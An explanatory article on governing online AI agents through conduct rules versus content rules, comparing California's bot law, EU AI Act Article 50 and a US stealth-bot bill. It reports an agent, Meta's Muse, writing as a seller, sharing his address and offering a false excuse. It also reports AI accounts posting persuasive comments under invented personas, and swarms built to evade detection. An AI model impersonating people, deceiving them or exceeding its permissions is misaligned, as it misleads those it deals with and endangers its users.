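# Behavior-Based and Content-Based Rules for Autonomous AI Agents Online

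## What conduct rules and content rules are

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that pursues a goal over many steps and acts online through accounts, browsers or programming interfaces. Agents shop, book, post, answer messages and bargain for people and companies, often with little supervision. Legislators, platforms and researchers disagree about how to govern them, and much of the disagreement is about what should trigger a rule. A conduct rule, also called a behavior-based rule, applies because of how an account behaves, whatever it says. For example, it might cover an account that software runs without disclosure, or a thousand accounts that one person secretly runs as if they belonged to unrelated people. A content rule applies because of what a message says or depicts, whoever sends it.

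In 2024, two accounts on X under the names Sue Williamson and Ricardo Abbott posted pro-Russian opinions while posing as ordinary Americans. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations*, both were AI-generated personas in a Kremlin-backed bot farm, which the US Department of Justice disrupted that July. Real Americans are free to post pro-Russian opinions, so a rule about content would have given the government little to act on. The problem was that the accounts pretended to be Americans and had a foreign government behind them.

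### Agents and their operators

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, required four properties. The system must do most of a task on its own, though it may turn to its user for critical decisions. It must pursue a high-level goal, such as "make money", by breaking it into parts, which in practice meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change something beyond the conversation. It must also cope with vague instructions and new tasks. An ordinary bot, such as an account that automatically reposts every message with a certain hashtag, fails most of these tests. Legislators wrote early disclosure laws with that sort of bot in mind.

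Agents reach the outside world in two ways. Some use an application programming interface (API), a channel that a service provides so that other programs can send it requests. The service's operator then knows that the requests come from software, and can usually tell whose. Other agents use a web browser the way a person does. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) was an early example. The model receives a screenshot, chooses the next step from that image and its previous actions, and uses a virtual mouse or keyboard to carry it out. It then receives a new screenshot and repeats the process until it judges the task complete or needs the user. The 2025 version prompted the user to confirm before it entered login details or answered a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that sites use to screen out software.

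An agent that works through a browser can use almost any site built for people, with no arrangement between the site's owner and the agent's maker. How easily the site can recognize the agent then depends largely on the maker. Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, the makers of seven of the 30 products published stable identifiers and network addresses that sites could use to verify the agent. Six products sent requests that looked something like those of an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a site could confirm where they came from. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI.

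The operator is the person or organization that deploys an agent and sets its goal. A commentator for Tech Policy Press warned in 2026 against treating agents as just users, since an agent stands between a person or organization and the network, much as a broker or insurance agent does, and may serve that person or organization badly. The operator may be a different company from the one that made the software. When a business builds an agent with tools from HubSpot, a maker of sales and marketing software, the business writes the instructions and sets the triggers, HubSpot supplies the platform, and OpenAI supplies the underlying model. Neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see what the other has contributed. Makers of such products generally leave it to the business customer to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Because software cannot pay a fine, any rule for agents has to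 specify which of these parties must obey it.

### Who can make the rules

Platforms have done most of the rule-making so far. In *Social Media Bots*, Stricklin (2020) reviewed the policies of six American platforms, including Facebook, Twitter and YouTube, and found that they seldom regulated bots as such. The platforms relied on conduct rules about automation, fake accounts and misrepresentation, spam, and artificial amplification (inflating a post's apparent popularity). The companies have mixed motives in enforcing these rules, because bots increase the user numbers that shareholders watch.

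Website owners can also set terms for automated visitors. The traditional tool is robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that collect pages in bulk) should stay away from. Compliance is voluntary, and makers of agents dispute whether the file covers them. Perplexity, whose Comet browser contains an agent, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant". Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. That dispute did not involve anyone's opinions, which shows that conduct rules are also useful outside politics.

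Legislatures can regulate both operators and platforms. California requires some bots to disclose themselves, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess risks that include coordinated manipulation. Legislatures can also limit what platforms forbid. The AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill from US senator Mark Warner, would make covered platforms admit authorized third-party agents "on the same terms as a user", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Agents would need documented authorization that users can revoke and would have to keep records of their actions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Such a law would presumably still let a platform punish an agent for deceiving people, but not for being an agent.

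### One post, four publishers

Suppose a county is about to vote on a ballot measure and this false post appears: "Measure 4 will close the county hospital. Vote no." The platform has a content rule against false claims about what a ballot measure would do. Its disclosure rule requires accounts run by software to say so. Its coordination rule forbids accounts under common control to pose as independent, and its scale rule limits each operator to ten accounts. The table shows which rules would prohibit the post, depending on who publishes it. In the last row, a single operator runs all 1,000 accounts, labels none of them, and gives each the identity of a different local resident.

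| Publisher | Content rule | Disclosure rule | Coordination rule | Scale rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Yes | No | No | No |
| One undisclosed agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One labeled agent | Yes | No | No | No |
| 1,000 linked agent accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the claim about the hospital were true, every entry in the content column would change to "No" and the rest of the table would stay the same. A practical way to tell the two kinds of rule apart is therefore to change only the words or only the publisher and see which change affects the outcome. The table also shows that the person and the labeled agent get the same result under every rule. Conduct rules of this sort allow machines to take part in an argument, provided they do so openly and in small numbers.

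If all 1,000 accounts carried labels naming their operator, they would no longer break the disclosure and coordination rules, and only the scale rule would stop them from posting a true message. A scale rule that capped posts per hour instead of accounts per operator would miss them too, because each account posted only once. Software that searches for identical posts at the same hour may also flag people who break none of the three conduct rules, such as 1,000 hospital workers who agree at a union meeting to post the same sentence that evening. Political campaigns also routinely enlist supporters for coordinated posting, as the researcher Shannon McGregor has pointed out, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

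### Actors, behavior and content

*Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divides online deception campaigns into three elements: manipulative actors, deceptive behavior and harmful content. Camille François was then at Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, and researchers and platforms widely adopted her scheme. Her scheme includes a trigger that the table leaves out, the actor. A rule about actors would catch any of the four posts if, and only if, the person or operator behind it were on a forbidden list.

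Facebook applied an actor rule in April 2018, when it removed pages and accounts solely because they were controlled by the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll farm" that had interfered in the 2016 US election. François and douek (2021) recount the episode in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*. Actor rules suit well-funded adversaries who would otherwise return with new accounts, and governments can help by sharing what they know about these adversaries. But investigators first have to identify adversaries who keep refining their disguises. Actors can be hard to classify even when state ownership is open. When Twitter barred state-controlled media from buying advertisements in 2019, François expected it to struggle to tell them from independent public broadcasters. She also thought that banning anonymity would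 silence vulnerable people and do little to stop a military intelligence service.

In François's account, deceptive behavior covers the techniques that make a few people look like many, from networks of bots to paid engagement. Platforms had converged on policing such behavior (Meta's policy on "coordinated inauthentic behavior" is the best-known result), and François thought consumer protection law might suit it well. Her main worry was that outsiders cannot check how platforms enforce these rules, because the platforms hold nearly all the evidence. At the time, they also seldom explained how they detected deception or how a user could appeal a mistake. They had long policed spam with as little explanation, but she wanted far more scrutiny when they removed political accounts and posts.

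Her example of a law about behavior was California's, but that law also depends partly on content. It applies to a person who uses a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, for the purpose of deceiving them about the content of the message, in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. Hiding the bot is conduct, but whether the message seeks a sale or a vote depends at least partly on what it says.

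Regulators probably turned to content first because every user can see and judge it. François warned that regulators struggle to define categories such as "hate speech" and "violent extremism", and that human rights law protects much of the speech they consider harmful. Content rules can also miss the most skilled campaigns altogether. In *Briefing for the United States House of Representatives*, Francois and Nimmo (2019) argued that fakes get the most attention, while their effect depends on how they spread and who is behind them. According to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript of the September 2019 hearing, François told the committee that the most sophisticated actors tend to use authentic material against their targets. A rule against falsehood would not cover such material.

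Two cases in her paper support different kinds of rules. In March 2019 Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and announced that it had acted on "their behavior, not the content they posted". Later analysis found that the material included hate speech and doctored pictures of politicians in wheelchairs, so Facebook had removed harmful content without having to judge it. In the other case, on September 11, 2014, seemingly unconnected Twitter accounts spread false news of a toxic chemical accident in St. Mary Parish, Louisiana. Officials soon realized that there had been no accident, but the coordination between the accounts came to light later, and platforms and the US government took years to confirm that the Internet Research Agency ran them. The content could be judged much sooner than the accounts' behavior or who was behind them.

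François wrote that regulators had exaggerated the role of content, but also that policies built around a single type of remedy would fall short. In Brookings' *Adding a ‘D’ to the ABC disinformation framework*, Alexandre Alaphilippe, who directs the research group EU DisinfoLab, proposed adding distribution, meaning the platform's own design, to her three elements. EU DisinfoLab had found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm promoted the pages of a French white supremacist group, whose following grew to nearly half a million. Rules about the accounts that post would not have changed what the algorithm recommended.

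### The argument from avoiding an arbiter of truth

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues made the main argument for conduct rules in the age of AI agents in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026). They write about swarms, which are groups of AI agents that coordinate toward one goal while varying what each says and adapting to responses. One harm they describe would occur even if everything the agents posted were true. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, but a crowd's judgment is worth more than an individual's only if its members judge independently. A thousand agents under one operator falsely appear to be independent.

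Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to scan their traffic for patterns of coordination that independent people would be unlikely to produce. To act on such a pattern, a platform needs to know where the accounts come from and whether they work together, but not whether their message is right. Nobody then has to take on what they call the "intractable role of a central arbiter of truth".

"Intractable" may be too strong a word, since the same passage concedes that professional fact-checkers have proved "remarkably accurate and consistent". If so, the bigger problem with content rules is not telling true from false but giving someone the authority to do it for everyone else. A government or company with the power to remove falsehoods could abuse it, and the losing side in a political dispute would suspect abuse even if there were none. A rule against posing as 1,000 residents applies equally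 to both sides of the Measure 4 campaign, and an official can enforce it without taking a position on the hospital. This seems the better version of the argument, and it holds even if fact-checkers are accurate.

Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who testified alongside François in 2019, rejected Facebook's defense of its decision to leave up an altered video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House. Facebook had said that it was not the arbiter of truth, and Farid replied that everyone knew the video was fake. He granted that some material falls into a gray area, but wanted platforms to deal with the clear cases first. His example is a reason not to rely on conduct rules alone, because those rules don't prohibit real people from sharing a doctored video under their own names.

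Conduct rules also face other doubts. The line between honest and deceptive behavior may not be clear, because deciding what counts as coordination or inauthenticity is "far from a value-free judgment call", as evelyn douek, François's co-author, wrote in the essay behind the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020). Hidden conduct is hard to detect, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements. An agent that openly declares itself can still do harm, as the labeled agent in the table does when it tells voters that their hospital will close.

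## Laws that require automated accounts to identify themselves

A disclosure mandate is a conduct rule that creates a legal duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine. Its drafters must settle who bears the duty, what triggers it, what the notice must contain, who is exempt and what the penalty is. California's bot law of 2018, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act and a bill that three members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026 differ on all of these points. An agent that does not identify itself can therefore violate one of these texts and comply with the other two.

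### California's BOT Act

Governor Jerry Brown signed *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), the "BOT Act", in September 2018, and it took effect the following July. It applies to any "person" who uses a bot to communicate or interact with someone in California online, including companies, governments and government agencies.

Under the act, a bot is an automated account for which "all or substantially all of the actions or posts" are not the result of a person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, worked on amendments with the bill's author, Senator Robert Hertzberg. The group liked this wording because it excludes people who schedule their tweets or set up a vacation responder. ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, pointed out that the meanings of "substantially all" and "the result of a person" had not yet been settled. Agents make the second phrase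 harder to apply, since an agent writes its own messages but pursues a goal that a person set.

The required share of automated activity is just as uncertain. Suppose an agent writes 80 of an account's 100 posts in a month and the owner writes the other 20. It is unclear whether 80 percent is "substantially all." If the owner also likes 300 posts by hand, the agent is responsible for only a fifth of the account's 400 actions, and the account is almost certainly not a bot.

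The operator must also intend to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the message. Hiding that the account is a bot is therefore not enough. Suppose a bot posing as a local resident born in the county hospital says, correctly, that Measure 4 would close it. The operator could argue that it deceived nobody about the content. The state could reply that the claim to have been born there is also part of the content. The act does not settle the point, so whether it applies may depend on whether a message is true.

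The deception must also be intended to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote in an election. The act therefore doesn't cover a hidden bot that spreads a false rumor about a chemical accident, as the Internet Research Agency's accounts did in 2014, or one that floods state senators with fake letters about a pending bill.

An operator who discloses that the account is a bot is not liable if the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot deals with. The notice does not have to name the operator.

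A bot that deceives buyers on a small forum seems to violate the act just as one on Facebook would. EFF took the law to target only large platforms, because it defines an "online platform" as a public site or app with at least 10 million monthly US visitors for most of the preceding year. The enacted text does not support that reading, because the term matters only in a clause that exempts the service providers of such platforms. In late August 2018 the bill still defined a bot as an automated account "on an online platform", according to a letter from Consumers Union (2018), the advocacy division of Consumer Reports, but the final version lacks those words. Because of the exemption, Facebook has no duty under the act to look for bots or label them.

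California's bot law names no penalty. It also gives private citizens no right to sue, as the law firm Akin noted in *California's New Bot Law Prohibits Use of Undeclared Bots* (2019), though regulators and plaintiffs may try to bring claims under the state's unfair competition law.

### What the legislature removed

Hertzberg's original bill was much broader. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1001* (2018) describes a March 2018 version that would have banned any undisclosed bot meant to mislead people, whatever its purpose. It would also have required platforms to let users report suspected bots, respond promptly and send the state's attorney general regular reports. A later draft gave platforms 72 hours to investigate a reported account and decide whether to label or remove it. It also prescribed the form of the notice, including larger or contrasting type for text and at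 least four seconds on screen for video.

In June 2018 the California Legislature removed the platform duties and the rules on form from the bill, and added the conditions about deceptive content, sales and votes. EFF had pressed for much of this. It argued that platforms can only guess whether a person runs an account, using signs such as its network address, mouse movements or typing rhythm, and that they would misjudge people who use privacy tools or dictate their posts. Removing a reported account would have satisfied the 72-hour rule, so platforms would have had little incentive to check first, and trolls could have used reports to silence opponents. EFF also complained that the original bill covered bots made for parody or art. It objected more to the bill's breadth and its methods for finding and punishing hidden bots than to labeling itself.

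Consumers Union opposed the narrowed bill because it thought the definition of a bot would miss most of the problem. It believed a considerable majority of fraudulent operations were not fully automated, and gave the example of one person who runs 100 accounts as a full-time job. Some of the likes and reposts might be automatic, but people probably wrote most of the content. It asked the legislature to wait a session and focus on artificial amplification instead of automation, which in effect meant a rule about coordination or scale. AI agents have since weakened its factual premise, because one operator can now leave the writing to software as well.

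### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 contains several transparency duties, which have applied since August 2, 2026. The most important one for agents, Article 50(1), falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider must design the system so that people who interact directly with it learn that it is AI. Unlike California's law, this duty applies whether or not anyone intended to mislead, whether or not the message is true, and whether it concerns a sale, an election or something else.

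The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which systems must identify themselves under Article 50. The AI system must have a two-way exchange with a person, though it may start the exchange itself. Simple automatic replies that follow fixed rules are not AI, so the duty does not cover them. A rule-based account that reposts every message with a certain hashtag can therefore count as a bot under California law without being subject to Article 50.

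The guidelines apply the disclosure duty to AI agents that perform tasks such as making bookings, managing correspondence, negotiating contracts and buying things. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often cannot predict whom an agent will meet once customers deploy it. In that case, they should build and instruct it to disclose itself wherever it is reasonably likely to meet a person. At key steps, such as when it asks for authorization, the agent should also remind its own user that it is artificial. Exchanges between agents that no person will see are exempt.

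The duty to name the principal goes further than Article 50(1) itself, which requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, so a provider whose agent admitted to being software but kept its client's name secret could argue that it had complied with the Article. The Commission wants the principal named because someone who bargains with an agent needs to know who gave it authority and who answers for what it agrees to.

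The Commission is stricter than California about the form of the notice. A line in the terms of service is not enough, and neither is an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant". One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but riskier settings, such as financial advice or AI companions, probably call for reminders. The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. The guidelines mention verifiable credentials as one way for agents to identify themselves.

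Providers need not disclose what is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, but the Commission wants to limit this exception to cases where "almost no doubt" remains. The exception covers a coding assistant that only professional developers can use and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game, but not a help-desk chatbot on a public website. Systems used only for scientific research are also exempt, as are systems that the law authorizes for investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report offenses. Open-source systems are not exempt.

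Article 50(1) makes the provider responsible for disclosure, which the industry usually leaves to the business customer. Under the guidelines, a company that sells a ready-made agent remains responsible however its customers use it. A group that builds its own agent and runs it under its own name is also a provider, so it can't avoid the duty by operating a private bot farm. However, Article 50(1) imposes no duty on an operator who takes someone else's agent and suppresses its notice, even though the operator alone chose to deceive.

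Article 50(4) requires deployers, meaning those who use an AI system under their own authority, to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. A campaign whose agent published the Measure 4 claim would have to label it. The duty does not apply if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text, at least checking its facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. Individuals acting in a purely personal capacity are also exempt. Unlike the duty in Article 50(1), this one depends on the subject of the text, so an AI-generated fantasy novel needs no label. Matters of public interest are much broader than the elections and sales covered by California's law, and include public health, the courts and consumer safety.

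Companies that violate either duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rules may complain to the national authorities. Systems already on the market had to comply with Article 50(1) from the first day it applied.

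### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

The *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), H.R. 9915, concerns a different kind of concealment, in which software collects web pages while posing as an ordinary reader. Representative Laurel Lee of Florida introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis, and the House referred it to its Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Office of Rep. Laurel Lee's *Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* lists the bill's supporters, mostly publishers such as The New York Times, News Corp and Condé Nast, along with Reddit. They complain that AI companies' software collects their pages this way.

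The bill defines a bot as any software that accesses a website or other internet source, whether or not it has an account or posts anything, and it names AI agents explicitly. Taken literally, the definition also covers web browsers, because it lists "client" and "user agent", terms that engineers also use for browsers. A bot is a "stealth bot" if it does not disclose its identity and purpose in advance. To avoid that label, a bot must send an accurate user-agent string, the short text with which software identifies itself to a site, and declare how it will use the pages, such as for search indexing or model training. The declaration must reach the website operator in a format the operator can access, but the bill does not require disclosure to the site's other users.

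The bill contains two bans. The first forbids anyone to deploy a stealth bot in a manner reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation. An agent that reads articles for its user might burden a publisher commercially, even if it makes few requests, because the user never sees the advertisements. The second forbids intentionally making a bot look like a human visitor when its work serves a generative AI system, even if the site suffers no burden. Almost every AI agent depends on a generative model, so the second ban would probably apply to an agent that deliberately posed as a person's browser.

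Under the bill, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could seek civil penalties of up to $53,000 per violation. State attorneys general could also sue, but private citizens could not. The FTC would have no power to issue regulations, so courts would have to decide what "purpose" an agent must declare when its user has given it several tasks at once.

The table compares the three texts. The Article 50 column covers only the duty in Article 50(1).

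| Element | SB 1001 (California) | Article 50(1) (EU) | H.R. 9915 (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In effect since July 2019 | In effect since August 2026 | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Who bears the duty | Whoever uses the bot | The AI system's provider | Whoever deploys, directs or disguises the bot |
| What triggers it | Hiding a bot to deceive someone about a message and win a sale or a vote | Direct interaction between an AI system and a person | An unidentified visit likely to burden a site, or a disguise as a human user in connection with generative AI |
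| Who must receive notice | The person addressed | The person addressed | The website operator |
| Content of the notice | That it is a bot | That it is AI and, under the guidelines, whom an agent represents | The bot's identity, nature and purpose |
| Main exemptions | Service providers of online platforms | Obvious cases, criminal investigation, pure research | None |
| Maximum penalty | None in the act | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover | $53,000 per violation |

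### The Muse keyboard sale

In late September 2026 Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, Meta's AI agent, handle the sale. According to Fortune's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026), Muse made a deal with a buyer, gave them Robb's home address and answered "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account when they arrived. Robb was out and knew nothing about it.

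The buyer, Usman, who had come with his wife and daughter, gave up after 20 minutes. An hour later he received an apology for having "got tied up". He told the Guardian that he had thought he was talking to Robb the whole time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which summarizes the newspaper's report. Robb had entered the address as the pickup location but said he never gave Muse permission to share it. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), he blamed a standing setting for Marketplace messages and had expected Muse to ask for his approval again before any visit.

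None of the three texts governs a sale in Toronto. If the buyer had been in California, SB 1001 would probably still not apply, even though the exchange concerned a sale and Muse's messages led Usman to believe he was dealing with a person. Robb's account was his own, and a few messages by an agent would not make substantially all of its activity automated. Robb also could not have intended to mislead a buyer he had never heard of. A plaintiff might have a stronger argument about Meta's intent, since the company designed an agent that wrote as Robb, but would have to show that Meta did so to deceive buyers about the content of messages. Meta could also invoke the exemption for service providers, because it runs the platform where the sale took place.

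The same sale in the EU would fairly clearly violate Article 50(1). Muse negotiated directly with a person to whom it was not obvious that Muse was an AI, and it did not disclose this in any of the reported messages. Meta, as the provider, would be responsible regardless of what Robb had authorized or what anyone intended. Under the guidelines, Muse should also have presented itself as acting for Robb instead of writing as though it were him. Meta would find it hard to defend the apology for having "got tied up".

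H.R. 9915 would do little for Usman. Muse is a bot under the bill, but the bill entitles the website's operator to notice, and the operator here was Meta, which also made Muse. Meta presumably knew that its own software was using the account, and one keyboard sale does not burden the site. A lawyer could argue that Muse violated the bill's ban on disguises by posing as "a human user", but the ban seems to concern disguises aimed at the site and would have to be extended to cover those aimed at other users. The bill would apply more clearly if a rival company's agent had conducted the sale while posing as an ordinary browser. Even then, the disclosure could help Facebook, but the buyer would still not know that an agent was involved.

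A notice would have corrected Usman's mistake about whom he was dealing with and might have prompted him to confirm the pickup with Robb, but it would not have stopped Muse from giving out the address. Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that it remained unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

### Accounts that a person and an agent share

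Future automated accounts will probably look more like Robb's than like the fully automated bot that California had in mind, because many people will let an agent answer some of their messages and write the rest themselves. In 2018, EFF used the word "centaur" for an account run by a human-machine team and warned that platforms would struggle to classify such accounts. Each of the three texts leaves these accounts a way to avoid its requirements, because each measures automation in a different unit.

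California's law applies to the account as a whole, so the owner's own activity reduces the share that counts as automated, as in the example of the 300 likes. A dishonest operator can exploit this by having an employee like and post some things by hand from every account. The owner's activity elsewhere on the site does not help a buyer who has dealt only with the agent.

The EU's disclosure rule applies closer to the level of the single message than the account. When a service mixes AI replies with human ones, the Commission expects disclosure for the AI-generated ones, so Robb's years of ordinary posts would not have helped Meta. The Commission exempts messages that people have "properly reviewed and sent" as the main parties to the conversation. If Muse had drafted the messages and Robb had read and sent each one, Usman would have had no right to know that software wrote them. That seems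 reasonable for a single seller, who would at least have known that a buyer was coming. It is less reassuring when an employee of a political consultancy spends all day approving an agent's replies under a dozen names, which at a minute each would be 480 replies in an eight-hour shift. The Commission says that the mere possibility of human review is not enough, but a recipient cannot tell whether the reviewer read a message carefully or approved it unread.

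H.R. 9915 regulates automated visits to websites. Suppose a person logs in to a site, solves its CAPTCHA, and then lets an agent take over the open browser window. The user-agent string correctly identifies the browser, and a real customer did log in, but the site receives no statement of the agent's purpose. The agent may well be a stealth bot for that reason, but deploying one is illegal only if it is likely to burden the site. The ban on disguises requires intent, and the user can argue that the site had a human user all along.

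### Newer state laws and the federal response

California legislators have tried to rewrite their definition of a bot. Assembly Bill 410 would have covered any automated account or application that "a reasonable person could believe is a human being", according to the text in AGORA's database entry *California AB 410* (2025). It would also have required bots to answer truthfully if asked whether they were bots, according to the technology trade association CCIA. But it kept the phrase "substantially all", so shared accounts would have remained a problem. A Senate committee held the bill in August 2025, and AGORA still listed it as a proposal in April 2026.

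California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbots are AI if a reasonable user could otherwise take them for human. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. These laws protect a chatbot's own users, but would not protect a stranger contacted by someone else's agent.

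Other states require disclosure through consumer protection law. Utah's 2024 law, as amended in 2025, requires businesses to disclose their use of AI when a consumer clearly asks, and requires licensed professionals to disclose it without being asked in high-risk exchanges. Maine's 2025 law prohibits businesses from letting a chatbot mislead a reasonable consumer into believing it is human, unless they give clear notice. It comes closest to covering the Muse case, but it applies to trade and commerce, which may not include a private person selling one keyboard. Colorado's 2024 AI Act included a duty to disclose AI systems to consumers, with an exception for obvious cases much like the EU's, but in 2025 the legislature postponed the act until June 30, 2026.

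New York's legislature has also passed a counterpart to H.R. 9915 for news publishers, the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act. It was still awaiting the governor's signature in August 2026, according to TollBit (2026), a company that sells websites tools for managing AI bots.

Some federal politicians would rather replace such laws with a single national policy. In 2025 Republicans put a moratorium on state AI regulation into President Trump's budget bill, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it, according to TCAI's *AI Legislative Update* (2025). That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the disclosure duties stand unless Congress overrides them or a judge strikes them down. H.R. 9915 would not override them because it expressly preserves rights and remedies under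 state law, so New York could enforce a crawler law of its own alongside it.

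## Whether disclosure requirements can be enforced

To penalize an operator for hiding an agent, an authority has to notice that software runs the account, prove it, find the operator, have legal power over them, and impose a penalty larger than the gain from hiding. An authority that succeeded 70 percent of the time at each step would penalize about one violator in six.

### Noticing the software

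People often don't suspect that they are talking to an AI agent. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where members state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to comments that change their minds, which gave the researchers a measure of persuasion.

The 2025 draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* compared three kinds of comment. The first came from a model that saw only the post it was answering. The second came from a model that also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their posting history. The third came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and won deltas at three to six times the rate of human commenters. Some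 accounts claimed false personal histories, including one that posed as a rape survivor and another that posed as a counselor for trauma victims.

The forum's rules required members to disclose AI-written comments. According to the draft, no member voiced a suspicion that AI had written the experiment's comments. The moderators learned of the experiment only because the researchers told them in March 2025, after collecting their data, and the moderators told the members in late April. Reddit said that it had detected many of the accounts itself, but evidently not enough to stop the experiment. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. These consequences followed because the researchers confessed and had an employer that could discipline them, neither of which applies to a bot farm.

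Disclosure laws would not have helped much either. The accounts were not selling anything or seeking votes in an election, so California's BOT Act would not have applied. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act was not yet in force. Even today, the researchers could try to claim the Commission's exemption for messages that people review and send, because they said they had checked every comment before posting it.

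### Proving it

Platforms can search for hidden bots with automated detectors, but when bots are rare, even a good detector's flags are unreliable. Suppose 5 percent of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are bots, and a detector correctly classifies 95 percent of bots and 95 percent of people. It flags 47,500 of the 50,000 bots, but also 47,500 of the 950,000 people, so half of the flagged accounts belong to people. The table shows how this result changes with the detector's accuracy and the share of bots.

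| Share of accounts automated | Detector accuracy | Bots flagged | People flagged | People among the flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 47,500 | 47,500 | 50% |
| 5% | 99% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 16% |
| 5% | 80% | 40,000 | 190,000 | 83% |
| 1% | 95% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 84% |

In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. A flag that is right exactly half the time falls just short of that standard, and it does not show whether substantially all of the account's activity was automated or what the operator intended. For 95 percent of the flagged accounts to be bots, the detector would have to catch the same 47,500 bots while wrongly flagging at most one person in 380.

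A second test would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same 95 percent accuracy, it would leave only 2,375 people wrongly flagged and still catch 45,125 bots. But both tests would probably flag someone who posts at odd hours in short, repetitive sentences. Human reviewers could also check flagged accounts. At five minutes each, the original 95,000 would take about 7,900 hours, or roughly four people working for a year. A large platform could easily afford that, but a prosecutor's office would struggle to.

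Studies since 2020 suggest that the 95 percent in the example is generous, at least for the tools available to outsiders. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, tested Botometer, then the tool that researchers used most often to find bots on Twitter. They tracked its scores over three months for 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or people, in English and German. The scores were imprecise, especially in German, and they varied enough over time that even a cautious threshold misclassified both bots and people. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-Based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as bots. They found no social bots, and most of the accounts clearly belonged to people.

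Newer bot detectors often report near-perfect accuracy on standard test data. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (Hays et al., 2023) shows that very simple rules using a few account features did almost as well. The data sets were easy because of how they had been collected and labeled, and detectors trained on some sets performed poorly on others. An official who relied on the reported accuracy would therefore be using a figure measured on a different population of accounts from the one the official has to check.

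Detectors that examine the text instead of the account are no better. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) cites evidence that leading detectors of AI-generated content often score below 80 percent and perform unevenly across languages and on paraphrased text. The third row of the table shows what would happen if a platform applied such a detector to every account.

Platforms' detectors are probably better than those of outside researchers, who lack evidence such as login addresses, device details and typing rhythm. Mistakes also matter less when a flag leads only to a request for more information. A person can answer a CAPTCHA in seconds, but a wrongful suspension can silence them and a wrongful prosecution can cost them thousands of dollars in legal fees.

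### Finding and reaching the operator

Proving that software runs an account does not identify who set its goal. A platform may hold a phone number, a payment record and a list of network addresses, but an operator can rent numbers and route traffic through other people's connections. Outsiders usually need a court order to see these records. The r/changemyview moderators knew who was running the accounts, again because the researchers had come forward.

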